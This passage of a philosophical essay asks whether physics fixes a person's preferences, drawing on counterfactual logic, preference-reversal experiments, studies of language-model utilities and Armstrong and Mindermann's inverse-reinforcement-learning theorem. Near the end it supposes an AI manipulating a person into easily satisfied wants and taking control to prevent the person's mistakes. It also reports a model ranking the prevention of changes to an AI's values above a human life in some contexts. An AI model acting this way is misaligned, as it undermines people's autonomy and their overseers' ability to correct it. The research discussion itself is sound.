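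A defender could restrict premise 3 to people, since nobody is a lookup table, but the premise would then rely on facts about the machinery that produces the answers as well as on the answers themselves. Human cases also cause difficulty. Block recounts an argument by Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach that someone who wants an ice cream will take one only if they recognise it and have no stronger reason to refuse. Behaviour therefore comes from combinations of beliefs and desires, and different combinations could produce the same behaviour. One guest might drink tea because he enjoys it, while another finds it disgusting but has an overwhelming desire to seem to enjoy it. If a preference is a judgement that takes everything into account, as Hausman holds, then both guests prefer to drink the tea. They still differ in what they like and why they drink it, and the difference would matter to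 a host who cared about them.

If Karl, the table and the maximiser instead have the same values, the internal mechanism is irrelevant, and a robot that only looks up entries wants tea as much as Karl does. Michael Dummett took this side in a related debate. He held that a robot that behaved like a language speaker would deserve as much as a human to be credited with understanding, however different its insides. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. Daniel Dennett proposed, as a compromise, that sensible behaviour is enough for intelligence if the system avoids a search that grows exponentially. Block answered that this is already a condition on the mechanism.

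Block's argument is stronger, at least about the table. In one of Block's examples, a man plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly by copying each one's moves against the other. Once we learn how he does it, we stop crediting him with brilliance, and the table's replies are copied in much the same way. Anyone who insists that only behaviour matters also has to extract values from π alone, but we could not tell from the tea-and-coffee device's policy whether it wanted tea.

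Yet some differences in mechanism surely don't matter. Block imagines Martians who behave like us but reason in a different internal code, and thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. Other cases are harder to judge. Block also describes a computer that controls a robot by calculating the path of every particle in your body. Block believes the computer does not think, but admits that the argument is incomplete. A functionalist might well count it as another embodiment of you. A bridging rule for preferences has to specify which differences in mechanism matter, and a complete physical description does not do this, even though it includes all of them.

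### Boundary and grain

The rule also has to specify which physical system is Karl. The answer function A(s, q) is exact once someone has decided which atoms belong to s, where the input q stops and the person starts, and how long to wait for a response. Karl's weight also depends on where the boundary is drawn, since he weighs slightly more if the tea in his stomach counts as part of him. But no reasonable boundary would double his weight, whereas a small change of boundary can reverse a preference. Suppose Karl has a poor memory and keeps notes on his colleagues. He chooses to work with Maria when he has his notebook and with Tom when he doesn't. He prefers Maria if the notebook is part of him, as his memory would be, but his preference is less clear if the notebook is only an outside influence.

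Putnam faced a boundary problem too. He didn't want a swarm of bees to count as a single creature in pain, so he added the condition that nothing able to feel pain can be divided into parts that each have the right organisation for pain. The condition is sensible, but it comes from our idea of what a subject of pain is, not from the physics of bees.

The length of time considered also matters. If we start the tea-and-coffee device in state L and keep asking it "tea or coffee?", the first answer is tea, the first two are a tie, and the first three give a majority for tea. People are less mechanical, but a smoker may want a cigarette at any given minute and still, over any given year, want to have quit.

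The remaining choice is the level of detail, or grain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale complain that philosophers make multiple realization look common by sorting mental states coarsely and brain states finely. At a fine enough grain, Karl is never in the same physical state twice, so "prefers tea" would have to refer to a new state at every moment. Fodor made the same point about money. If economists treated each physical form of money as a separate kind, their laws would have no exceptions, but only because economists would have no generalisations left to state. Coarser categories allow real generalisations, but with exceptions. Fodor wrote that in psychology these exceptions include lapses that physiology can explain and psychological theory can leave out.

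A lapse at one level of description may be a preference at another. Suppose Karl asks for tea on 97 mornings out of 100 and for coffee on the other three, each time after a bad night. On a coarse description, he prefers tea and slips three times. On a finer one, he prefers tea when rested and coffee when tired, and he never slips. Both descriptions are consistent with all the physical facts about his body, but someone making his breakfast after a bad night would serve him tea based on the first and coffee based on the second.

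## What a person would answer if asked

According to premise 2, physics fixes Karl's answer to every preference question. But the answer function A(s, q) takes an exact state s and an exact input q, and "does Karl prefer tea to coffee?" doesn't specify either. The input q depends on whether a waiter or a friend asks, whether they ask aloud or in writing, and which drink they name first. The state s depends on Karl's mood, how well he slept and the time of day. A change in s or q can change his answer.

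The same question can be put to a person in many ways. Some are unfair, for instance when the questioner threatens the person or lies about the options. If physics is deterministic, each exact, fair way of asking gets exactly one response, but the question itself gets one answer only if all those responses favour the same option.

Suppose Nadia works five days a week, and her employer could offer her four days at 80 per cent of her pay. We want to know whether she prefers the four-day week. She would respond to four forms of the question as follows.

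| Form of the question | Her answer favours |
|---|---|
| Her manager, on Monday morning: "Would you rather work four days for 80 per cent of your pay, or stay as you are?" | five days |
| Her manager, on Monday morning: "Would you give up a fifth of your pay to have Fridays off?" | five days |
| A friend, on Friday evening: "Would you rather have Fridays off on 80 per cent of your pay, or carry on as you are?" | four days |
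| An anonymous survey: "Imagine you work four days a week. Would you give up your Fridays to earn a quarter more?" | four days |

All four forms offer the same two options, because 100 is a quarter more than 80. The physical facts fix all four responses, which split evenly between four days and five. We could discard the manager's questions because Nadia wants to seem keen at work, which leaves two answers for four days and none for five. Or we could discard the survey because it tells her to imagine a job she doesn't have, which leaves a majority for five days. Both objections are reasonable, and someone who knew the position of every particle in Nadia's body would still have to choose between them.

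Asking the question in more forms doesn't help unless we also decide how much weight to give a friend's question compared with a manager's. We can't assume the tie means Nadia is indifferent. If she were, a small rise in the four-day pay should make her choose four days in every form, and it might not.

A defender of premise 2 could say that these are four different questions, each with its own definite answer. This defends the premise but makes it much less useful, because an employer who has to set Nadia's hours needs an answer to the question the four forms have in common.

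Many questions about preferences don't have this problem. Nadia would say she would rather keep her present job than lose a hand, no matter who asked her or when. How many of a person's preferences are this robust is an empirical question.

### Questions that nobody asks

Now suppose that nobody ever raises the subject with Nadia. Premise 2 covers this case too, so it relies on counterfactuals, which are statements such as "if someone had asked Nadia, she would have chosen the four-day week". On the standard account, developed by Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, this statement is true if she chooses the four-day week in the possible worlds where someone does ask her and which are otherwise most similar to the actual world.

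Stalnaker accepted a principle called conditional excluded middle, and Lewis rejected it. According to the principle, for any A and C, either C would be true if A were true, or C would be false if A were true. If the principle holds, either Nadia would have said yes if asked, or she would have said no (counting silence as a no).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* illustrates the dispute with an example Lewis took from Quine. Bizet was French and Verdi was Italian. If they had been compatriots, would Bizet have been Italian, or would Verdi have been French? Lewis thought that the closest worlds where both are Italian and the closest where both are French are equally similar to ours, so neither answer is true. Stalnaker allowed no ties, but held that it is vague which world is the most similar. On his view, one of the two answers is true however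 we make "similar" precise, so it is true that one or the other holds, but indeterminate which.

There are some good arguments for Stalnaker's principle. Most people think there is a 50 per cent probability that a fair coin nobody ever tosses would have landed heads if it had been tossed, and likewise for tails. The two outcomes exclude each other, so the probability that one of the two counterfactuals is true is 100 per cent, which is hard to explain if both are false. Also, "no one would decline if they were invited" seems to mean the same as "everyone would not decline if they were invited", as it should if the principle holds. In Lewis's favour, it seems right that Bizet might have been Italian and that Verdi might have been French, and each "might" appears to contradict the opposing "would".

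Neither Lewis's account nor Stalnaker's gives the defender a definite answer. Suppose that Nadia's manager asks her in some of the most similar worlds and her friend asks her in others, and that she chooses four days when one of them asks and five when the other does. For Lewis, it is false that she would have chosen four days and false that she would have chosen five. For Stalnaker, she would have chosen one or the other, but there is no fact about which, just as the holidaymaker has a single favourite but there is no fact about which it is. Nadia has a definite answer only if she gives the same one in every world that could count as most similar.

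The epistemic theory of vagueness helps the defender less here than it did with borderline baldness. In *Bivalence and subjunctive conditionals*, Williamson (1988) defended the principle that every statement is true or false, but still sided with Lewis. Williamson distinguished between negating a whole conditional and negating only its second half. "It is not the case that Nadia would say yes if asked" does not imply "Nadia would say no if asked", so "she would say yes" and "she would say no" can both be false without violating classical logic.

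Determinism alone does not settle what Nadia would answer if asked. The actual state of the world, together with the laws, entails that nobody asks her. To describe a world in which somebody does, we have to change something, and many different changes would do. Her manager might have opened a different spreadsheet, or her friend might have missed a bus and called her to pass the time. Determinism fixes exactly one answer for each altered state of the world, but it doesn't determine which altered state to consider. Similarly, even if every exact flick of the thumb has a fixed result, "if someone had tossed the coin" doesn't specify a flick.

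The defender can reply that A(s, q) avoids this problem because we stipulate that Nadia stays exactly as she is and the input is replaced with q. That gives a definite result, but we have to choose q, and different choices give different results. The defender could instead suggest that there is a brute fact about exactly which world would have been actual if someone had asked her. Hájek discusses and rejects a view of this kind in *Contra counterfactism*. Relying on such a fact would also be odd for the argument from physics, which was supposed to need only the physical state and the laws.

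### Whether ordinary counterfactuals are ever true

The philosopher Alan Hájek, in *Most Counterfactuals are False*, goes much further than Lewis. One of his arguments is that if a coin toss is chancy, nothing determines how an untossed coin would have landed, so "it would have landed heads" is false, even if the coin is heavily biased towards heads. Quantum mechanics seems to bring a little chance into almost everything, so Hájek concludes that most everyday counterfactuals are false for the same reason.

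Another of Hájek's arguments works under determinism. A thin glass might break wherever something strikes it, except on one tiny tough spot on its base. "If something struck the glass, it would break" is then false, because the blow might land on the tough spot. It is also false that if we were in Rome, Naples, Venice, Florence or Baghdad, we would be in Italy. A single bad case "poisons the whole counterfactual", however many good ones there are. There are likewise countless exact ways of asking a preference question, and a deviant response to one of them is enough to make it false that the person would give a particular answer if asked.

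If this is right, it isn't even true that Karl would choose tea over seawater if asked. The air molecules in the room could be in many different exact arrangements when someone asks him, and a few of those would send all the air into a corner and suffocate Karl before he could answer.

The usual reply is that the truth of a counterfactual depends on context. In ordinary conversation, we ignore freak events, so "he would choose tea" is true in that context. Hájek answers by contrasting counterfactuals with a remark at a party that all the beer is in the fridge. If the conversation later turns to all the beer in the world, the speaker can still insist that the remark was true. But someone who says "if I jumped, I would come down" and then learns about the freak cases feels pressure to take it back, since those cases were possible all along.

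A better reply is to replace "would" with "would very probably". Karl would very probably choose tea over seawater, and the possibility of a freak event doesn't make that false. But answers that are each highly probable can be very improbable together. Hájek's example is a coin that lands heads with probability 0.999999. Each of 100 million tosses is overwhelmingly likely to land heads, but the probability that they all do is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Likewise, if a person has a 99 per cent chance of giving the usual answer to each of 1,000 preference questions, and the chances are independent, the probability of getting the usual answer to all of them is about one in 23,000. So if we build a utility function from a person's most probable answers, we are almost certainly not recording what the person would say. We might be recording something better, but that needs an argument.

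Even if we set aside all freak events, ordinary ones still cause problems for premise 2, such as a friend asking Nadia about her job on a Friday evening.

### Questions too large to put to anyone

Some preference questions, such as Nesov's comparisons between entire histories of the world, cannot be asked adequately, because anyone who asks them has to summarise the histories. Suppose people are richer in one history, forests are larger in the other, and the two differ in millions of smaller ways. A person might choose one history after reading a summary that opens with incomes, and the other after reading a summary that opens with forests. Both summaries could be accurate and still omit a detail that would have changed the person's answer.

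If we decide that no summary is fair, F(Q) is empty. It is then trivially true that all fair forms favour the first history, since there are none that don't. For the same reason, all of them also favour the second, so the test gives no answer.

Even small questions become unmanageable when there are enough of them. A list of 500 outcomes contains 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 pairs. At ten seconds a pair, a person would need almost 350 hours to compare them all, and their state would change along the way. If the defender asks instead what the person would say with a bigger mind and unlimited time, the answer function belongs to an improved person, and someone has to specify the improvements.

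### Experiments on choosing, pricing and explaining

Psychologists have tested whether people give the same answer to different forms of a question. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, paired safe bets with long shots worth about the same on average. For example, one safe bet had a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. Its partner had a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. In the first experiment, 173 students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it.

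If a choice and a price both express how much someone values a bet, people should put the higher price on the bet they chose. The students chose the safe bet about half the time, but five out of six times that they did, they then put a higher price on the long shot. When they chose the long shot, they put a higher price on the safe bet only about 6 per cent of the time. The students had also rated how strongly they preferred the bet they chose, and these ratings were just as high when their prices later contradicted their choice, so indifference doesn't explain the result.

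No money was at stake in that experiment, but in a later one 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel and kept their winnings. They made every choice and set every price three times. Before the final round, the experimenter reminded them of their previous answers and urged them to think again. They still set a higher price on the bet they had rejected in 27 of the 48 cases where they chose the safe bet, and in 4 of the 36 where they chose the long shot.

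Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little, whereas people who choose between bets have no such starting point. Another of their experiments, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this. The size of the possible losses strongly predicted which bet people chose but had no effect on the prices, and the possible winnings affected only the prices.

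In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the effect again outside the laboratory, among casino patrons in Las Vegas. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) recount in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* that it also persisted in 1979, when the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tested it with stronger incentives and stricter controls, which they had expected to eliminate it or at least greatly reduce it.

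The price a person offers can also depend on things that have nothing to do with the goods. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed business students several products and asked whether they would buy each one for the last two digits of their social security number in dollars. The students then stated the most they would pay. Those whose digits were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, so their rankings made sense even though the amounts were largely arbitrary. Because the digits are effectively random, the same student would probably have offered a different amount with a different number.

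Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap immediately in only about 13 per cent of these trials. Many of the others gave reasons, sometimes mentioning features that only the rejected face had. The result is weaker evidence against stable preferences than the betting experiments are, because the participants may have forgotten which face they chose or trusted the photograph in their hand. But it suggests that someone's sincere explanation of a preference may not reveal what they preferred a few seconds earlier.

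### Whether the disagreements are noise

A defender can accept these results and say that people have stable preferences but report them with some noise, just as a person has a definite weight even if the bathroom scales flicker between two readings.

Some of the variation in people's answers looks like noise around a stable preference. Loomes and Pogrebna describe a 1951 experiment in which Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee repeatedly offered people a gamble with a one-third chance of losing 5 cents and a two-thirds chance of winning a prize of at least 5 cents. One participant always refused when the prize was 5 or 7 cents, always accepted when it was 16 cents, and accepted more often as the prize rose between those amounts. A natural interpretation is that this person's preference switches somewhere between 7 and 16 cents and the remaining variation is noise.

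Noise of this sort should average out over many repetitions. Loomes and Pogrebna used that idea to test preference reversals. They inferred how much each participant valued each bet from repeated choices between the bet and various sums of money. They also asked the same participants to price the bets directly, under a payment scheme that rewards honest prices. When they relied on choices alone, the reversals largely disappeared, and the few that remained were small. When they used the direct prices, the usual strong pattern of reversals returned. The noise reply therefore works well for repeated choices, but it doesn't explain why choosing and pricing disagree.

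Kenneth MacCrimmon and Maxwell Smith gave another version of the reply, which is that people may be unsure what a bet is worth to them. A safe bet that pays at most $4 can't sensibly be worth more than $4, but someone who is unsure could price a $16 long shot at almost anything below $16. Unsure people would then overprice long shots more often than safe bets, even without any bias towards large prizes. David Butler and Loomes later found some evidence for this. But this explanation is an awkward defence of well-defined values, since people may be unsure of the exact price because there isn't one.

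The defender's best reply is that choices reveal people's preferences and pricing distorts them. Loomes and Pogrebna's data fit this fairly well, since their participants overpriced all the bets. Still, the same physical processes in the same brains produced both the choices and the prices. If we trust the choices more, it is because we have a view about which of a person's responses count as mistakes.

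### Language models as a test case

In experiments on people, a question changes the person who hears it. Once Nadia has talked to her manager about Fridays, nobody can find out what she would have told her friend if her friend had asked first. Language models avoid this problem because their weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, stay the same from one conversation to the next. Researchers can ask a question one way, then start a new conversation and ask it another way, with the model in exactly the same state. They can also remove nearly all the randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, which makes the model always output the most probable next piece of text.

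*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind about films. When researchers repeated a question exactly at temperature zero, eight models gave almost perfectly consistent answers, with average consistency between 0.959 and 1. But when the researchers reworded the question with roughly the same meaning, the four larger models' rankings of the films correlated at only 0.843 to 0.884 on average, where 1 would mean identical rankings. These correlations are high enough to suggest that the rankings aren't arbitrary. The results also show that A(s, q) can be almost perfectly definite for each wording q even though the question those wordings share has no single exact answer.

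It is easy to mistake deterministic behaviour for evidence of well-defined values. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a paper on how the method of asking affects models' apparent values, states that its rankings reflect "genuine model propensities rather than artifacts of generation noise" because it used deterministic settings. Those settings rule out noise but not effects of wording, which is presumably why the study also worded every question in five ways.

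The most ambitious attempt to find a model's utility function is by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak", and made 23 models choose between pairs of them by answering "A" or "B". They usually repeated each question ten times and swapped the order of the outcomes. Then they fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome x varies randomly around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

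P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the function that turns a position on the standard bell curve into a probability. If μ(x) is far above μ(y), the model should nearly always choose x, and if the two are equal, it should choose x half the time.

The fit improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a loop like the holidaymaker's. When Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into other languages, relabelled the options or inserted long passages of unrelated computer code, the utilities barely changed in the two models they checked most closely. They concluded that coherent value systems emerge in language models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a similar pattern in seven newer models, where fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of new choices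 on average.

When two outcomes were close, however, a model often chose the same letter regardless of which outcome it stood for. GPT-4o tended to choose "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". The tea-and-coffee device behaves similarly in state L, where it outputs whichever drink comes first. Mazeika and colleagues averaged the answers from the two orders, which turns "always A" into an even split, and interpreted the split as indifference. They showed that utilities fitted to the averaged answers predict other choices better. That is a good reason to average, but a system that had no preference at all about some pairs, not even indifference, and defaulted to one letter would produce the same even split.

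In one study, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives from the same countries using two different scales. On a four-point scale with no middle option, it ranked the lives unequally, much as before. On a five-point scale that included "no preference", it chose that option in every comparison, so all 11 countries came out equal. They concluded that such outputs are mostly constructed in response to how the question is asked and don't reveal stable internal preferences.

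Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny favouring one country's people when asked outright, and they treated the forced choices as evidence of a hidden bias. They could be right. A hiring manager who claims no preference between two groups but always picks from the same one is probably biased. The choices could also come from a system that has no view but has to output something when "no preference" isn't available. The two teams agree on how GPT-4o responds to either form of the question, since Khan and colleagues reproduced the unequal ranking themselves. They disagree about which form shows what GPT-4o prefers, and running either form again wouldn't settle that.

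It might help to check whether the rankings predict anything besides answers to similar questions. According to *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Zhou and Ackerman tried to use models' preferences as incentives to improve their performance on tasks, and found no reliable effect. If someone claims to love Fridays off but never does anything to get them, we have some reason to doubt the claim. Mazeika and colleagues did find some link with behaviour. In free-form answers to questions such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

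Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far of how context affects these preferences. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, they collected over 1.2 million choices from five models, asking each question both on its own and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In one experiment on 50 outcomes, the overall rankings were very similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96. Saving lives ranked above receiving money, and receiving money above debt, whatever the task. But about 61 per cent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. When the task was a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's own values above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so in two regions for a video script and in none for the other contexts.

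These shifts were not just noise. In a related experiment, in which models ranked countries, Trhlik and colleagues compared the effects of context, paraphrasing and temperature on one model. Changing the context made a significant difference in 37 per cent of comparisons, compared with 10 per cent for paraphrasing and 5 per cent for temperature. The effect did not fade in more capable models. Of the five models, the smallest was the least sensitive to context and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that, across 30 models choosing between sooner and later rewards, some shifted by more than 20 percentage points depending on the scenario, while others hardly moved.

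It would be odd to treat a model's answers outside any task as the only ones that count, since people mostly use these models for tasks. Someone could object that a model writing a Reddit post is choosing what suits the post, much as Nadia tells her manager what a keen employee would say, so the question on its own is the fair form and the other contexts distort the answers. Trhlik and colleagues admit that they can't separate a change in preferences from a change in what the model infers the user expects. But in the experiment on outcomes, the question on its own produced the second most unusual rankings, after the Reddit post, so it was not a neutral midpoint between the other contexts.

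The disagreements matter most for trade-offs. A utility function should show how much of one good is worth giving up for another. For the typical pair of outcomes in this experiment, the largest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. The amount of money equivalent to one human life nearly doubled from one context to another. Similarly, nearly all the business students ranked the keyboard above the trackball, but the amount they would pay for it depended on their social security numbers. Someone dividing a budget between keyboards and other goods for a student would need that amount as well as the ranking, and the amount would depend on how they asked.

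## Dividing behaviour into goals and errors

To act on Karl's behalf, we would have to decide which of his responses express what he wants and which are mistakes, even if we had all the data about his behaviour that there could ever be. These data, his whole policy π, would go beyond what these experiments provide and include what he would tell a waiter, a friend or an anonymous survey, in any mood and after any night's sleep.

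Researchers in machine learning face a precise version of this problem. In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and a machine searches for behaviour that scores well on it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine instead observes someone's behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. Most methods assume that the person acts optimally or makes only random errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked how much anyone can infer without that assumption.

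This model describes a person by a pair (p, R). The reward function R gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1. The planner p turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. A pair is compatible with the person's policy π if p(R) = π. Premise 3 of the argument from physics requires a rule F that turns a person's answers into values, and a method for getting from π to R would be such a rule.

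### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof takes p to be the planner that outputs π for every reward function.

Suppose someone offers Iris coffee every morning. Her only possible actions are to take it or decline it, and she always takes it. At least three reward functions fit this behaviour.

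| Reward for taking | Reward for declining | Planner that makes her take it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | choose the action with the highest reward |
| −1 | 1 | choose the action with the lowest reward |
| 0 | 0 | take the coffee whatever the rewards are |

If taking the coffee scores 1, Iris wants it and gets it. If it scores −1, she would be better off without it but drinks it anyway. If everything scores 0, she doesn't care and drinks it out of habit. The second case, where the planner chooses the lowest reward, is quite ordinary as a description of a single choice. A commenter on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a LessWrong post about the theorem, gives the example of someone who would prefer not to drink so much coffee but can't wake up without it.

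A planner specifies which of two actions Iris would take under each of the three reward functions, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 planners and 8 × 3 = 24 planner-reward pairs. Learning that she takes the coffee eliminates 12 of the pairs but leaves four for each reward function, so the evidence favours none of them.

Probabilities don't help unless we already have a view about the planner. Suppose we think it equally likely that Iris wants coffee and that she wants to avoid it, and we are 95 per cent sure that she chooses the highest reward rather than the lowest. When we see her take the coffee, we should become 95 per cent sure that she wants it. That number is just our assumption about the planner, and watching her for another thousand mornings wouldn't change it. In general, the probability of the behaviour given a reward function is

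P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p),

and, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, this has no value until someone supplies P(p), the probability of each planner.

An AI that doesn't know R might hedge. Suppose it decides for Iris each morning and gives her coffee with probability q. If she wants coffee, her average score is 2q − 1, when it could have been 1. The shortfall, which researchers call regret, is 2 − 2q. If she wants to avoid coffee, the regret is 2q. The two regrets add up to 2, so at least one must be 1 or more, half the worst possible regret.

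Tom Everitt and colleagues proved a general version in 2017. Whatever the AI does, some reward function gives it at least half of the maximum regret. As in Iris's case, reversing the sign of a reward function R reverses every score, so the AI's regrets under R and −R add up to the gap between the best and worst scores possible under R. For the R with the widest gap, one of the two regrets must be at least half of that gap.

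These results are easy to prove because they assume nothing about the planner. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2018, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, thought adapting Everitt's theorem had taken little work and recommended putting more emphasis on the new result about simplicity.

### Ambiguities that leave the best action unchanged

Even a perfectly rational person's behaviour leaves something open about R, but most of this ambiguity is harmless. For instance, we can multiply every reward by a positive number and add a constant. If we multiply Iris's rewards of 1 and −1 by 5 and add 15, they become 20 and 10, and taking the coffee is still the better action. Choosing between the two sets of numbers is like choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit. (It stops being harmless when someone adds up the rewards of several people, since doubling one person's numbers doubles that person's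 influence on the total.)

Potential shaping is a subtler change. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each situation. Whenever the person moves from situation x to situation x′, add

γΦ(x′) − Φ(x)

to the reward, where γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. Suppose that γ = 1 and that walking home from work gives Karl a total reward of 3 if he goes through the park and 2 if he goes past the station. Let Φ be 10 for the park and 0 everywhere else. Karl now gets 10 extra for entering the park and loses 10 for leaving it, so the totals are still 3 and 2. Someone who looked at the new rewards might think that Karl is thrilled to reach the park and miserable to leave it, but an AI would recommend the same route.

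Some ambiguities do affect what an AI should do, but more observation can remove them if the person is rational. Karl walks to work every day, perhaps because he likes walking or because he is saving the bus fare. We can make the bus free and see whether he still walks. Armstrong and Mindermann contrast such cases with their own, in which someone who doesn't know the planner can't settle the matter by changing the environment, because π already includes what the person would do in every environment. The remaining reward functions also disagree about the best action, since one is the negative of another.

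### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann found that this principle does little to separate goals from errors, because even theories that seem contrived are hardly more complex than any other. One such theory is that Karl hates tea, loves traffic jams and always does the opposite of what he wants.

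Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. K(p, R) is the complexity of the pair (p, R). A standard way to make Occam's razor exact is to halve the probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit in its shortest program.

Armstrong and Mindermann then construct three pairs, which they call degenerate, from the policy alone.

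- The planner outputs π whatever the reward function is, and the reward is 0 for everything. On this account, Karl wants nothing and simply behaves as he does.
- The planner is greedy, meaning that it always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward function, R_π, gives 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else, much like the utility function of Nesov's maximiser. Karl wants to do exactly what he does, and he never makes a mistake.
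- The planner is anti-greedy, so it takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function is −R_π. Karl loses a point whenever he follows π, and he follows it every time. The two minus signs cancel out.

These pairs are simple because the shortest program for any compatible pair (p, R) needs only a little extra code to produce them. The extra code applies p to R, which gives π, and then turns π into any of the degenerate pairs. If this code takes at most c bits, each degenerate pair has complexity at most K(p, R) + c. This bound holds for every compatible pair, including the simplest, and c doesn't depend on how complicated the person is. If the simplest pair for Karl takes a billion bits and the extra code takes 500, each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,000,500 bits.

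The same trick works on the intended pair (p, R), meaning the pair we would regard as correct. Let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of the reward function before applying p. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy, π, as p applied to R. So if (p, R) fits Karl's behaviour, (−p, −R) fits it too, and is only slightly more complex, if at all.

A program's length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the intended pair is written "0" and every other pair takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to reasonable languages, in which simple operations such as reversing a sign take little code. The restriction seems fair, since nobody could design the special language without already knowing the intended pair.

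Other measures of simplicity do no better. Suppose we penalise programs for running slowly as well as for being long. The planner that ignores rewards adds almost no running time. A greedy planner that can read the reward function's code could recognise R_π and compute π's output only once, instead of once for each available action. We could also require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but we could still meet the requirement by using one pair in half of all situations and another in the rest.

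### What happens if an AI uses the wrong pair

Suppose Karl makes 100 choices, each between a right option that scores 1 and a wrong option that scores −1 on the intended reward function R. He chooses the right option 90 times and makes 10 mistakes. An AI then takes over the same choices and maximises whatever reward function it has inferred.

| Reward function the AI maximises | Right choices | Score on R | Regret |
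|---|---|---|---|
| R | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| R_π | 90 | 80 | 20 |
| 0 for everything, so it chooses at random | 50 on average | 0 on average | 100 |
| −R_π | 10 | −80 | 180 |
| −R | 0 | −100 | 200 |

Every row comes from a pair that predicts all of Karl's behaviour perfectly. The AI that maximises R_π only imitates Karl, including his mistakes. This looks almost acceptable, but one of the main reasons to infer someone's goals is to pursue them better than the person can.

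Treating everything Karl does as rational can be much worse when other people, or the AI itself, can influence him. His policy includes what he would do after watching manipulative advertisements, taking a drug or having coercive brain surgery. On R_π, whatever he does afterwards is what he wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an AI may then gain by changing a person into someone whose wants are easy to satisfy, even if it gives only a small probability to the theory that the altered behaviour reveals real wants. (Armstrong's machine with three buttons, on which an outsider can press one to change what the machine does, is a simplified version of this case.)

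Even an AI with the intended reward function would have a reason to take control from Karl, because he makes 10 mistakes that it could prevent. R could include a wish to run his own life, but someone would have to add it.

### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward function that nobody can derive from observation. They compare their theorem to David Hume's claim that statements about what is cannot by themselves establish what ought to be. In this comparison, π describes what Karl does, R describes what he should aim for, and a normative assumption connects the two.

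People judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. The theorem applies to human observers as well as machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must already share some normative assumptions. We don't notice these assumptions because nearly everyone we meet makes them too.

Existing methods of inverse reinforcement learning also rely on normative assumptions. A common one is noisy rationality, the assumption that a person chooses each action with probability proportional to e^V, where V is the action's value to the person. Suppose a smoker who wants to quit accepts nine out of every ten cigarettes. The ratio of the probabilities, 9 to 1, equals e to the power of the difference in value, so a cigarette must be worth ln 9 ≈ 2.2 more to the smoker than refusing it. More observations of the same behaviour would only strengthen this conclusion. Noisy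 rationality works when mistakes are random, but under it any mistake that a person makes most of the time counts as a goal.

It isn't clear how many normative assumptions we would need. Commenting on the LessWrong post where Armstrong presents the theorem, one reader suggested that a few obvious facts would be enough. The reader had picked up a kitchen knife that morning and made a sandwich, when they could have stabbed themselves instead. They argued that we can therefore reject any reward function that prefers the stabbing. Armstrong replied that excluding a particular bad reward function is easy and takes at most one bit of information, but that a great many others would remain, many of them simpler than the intended one.

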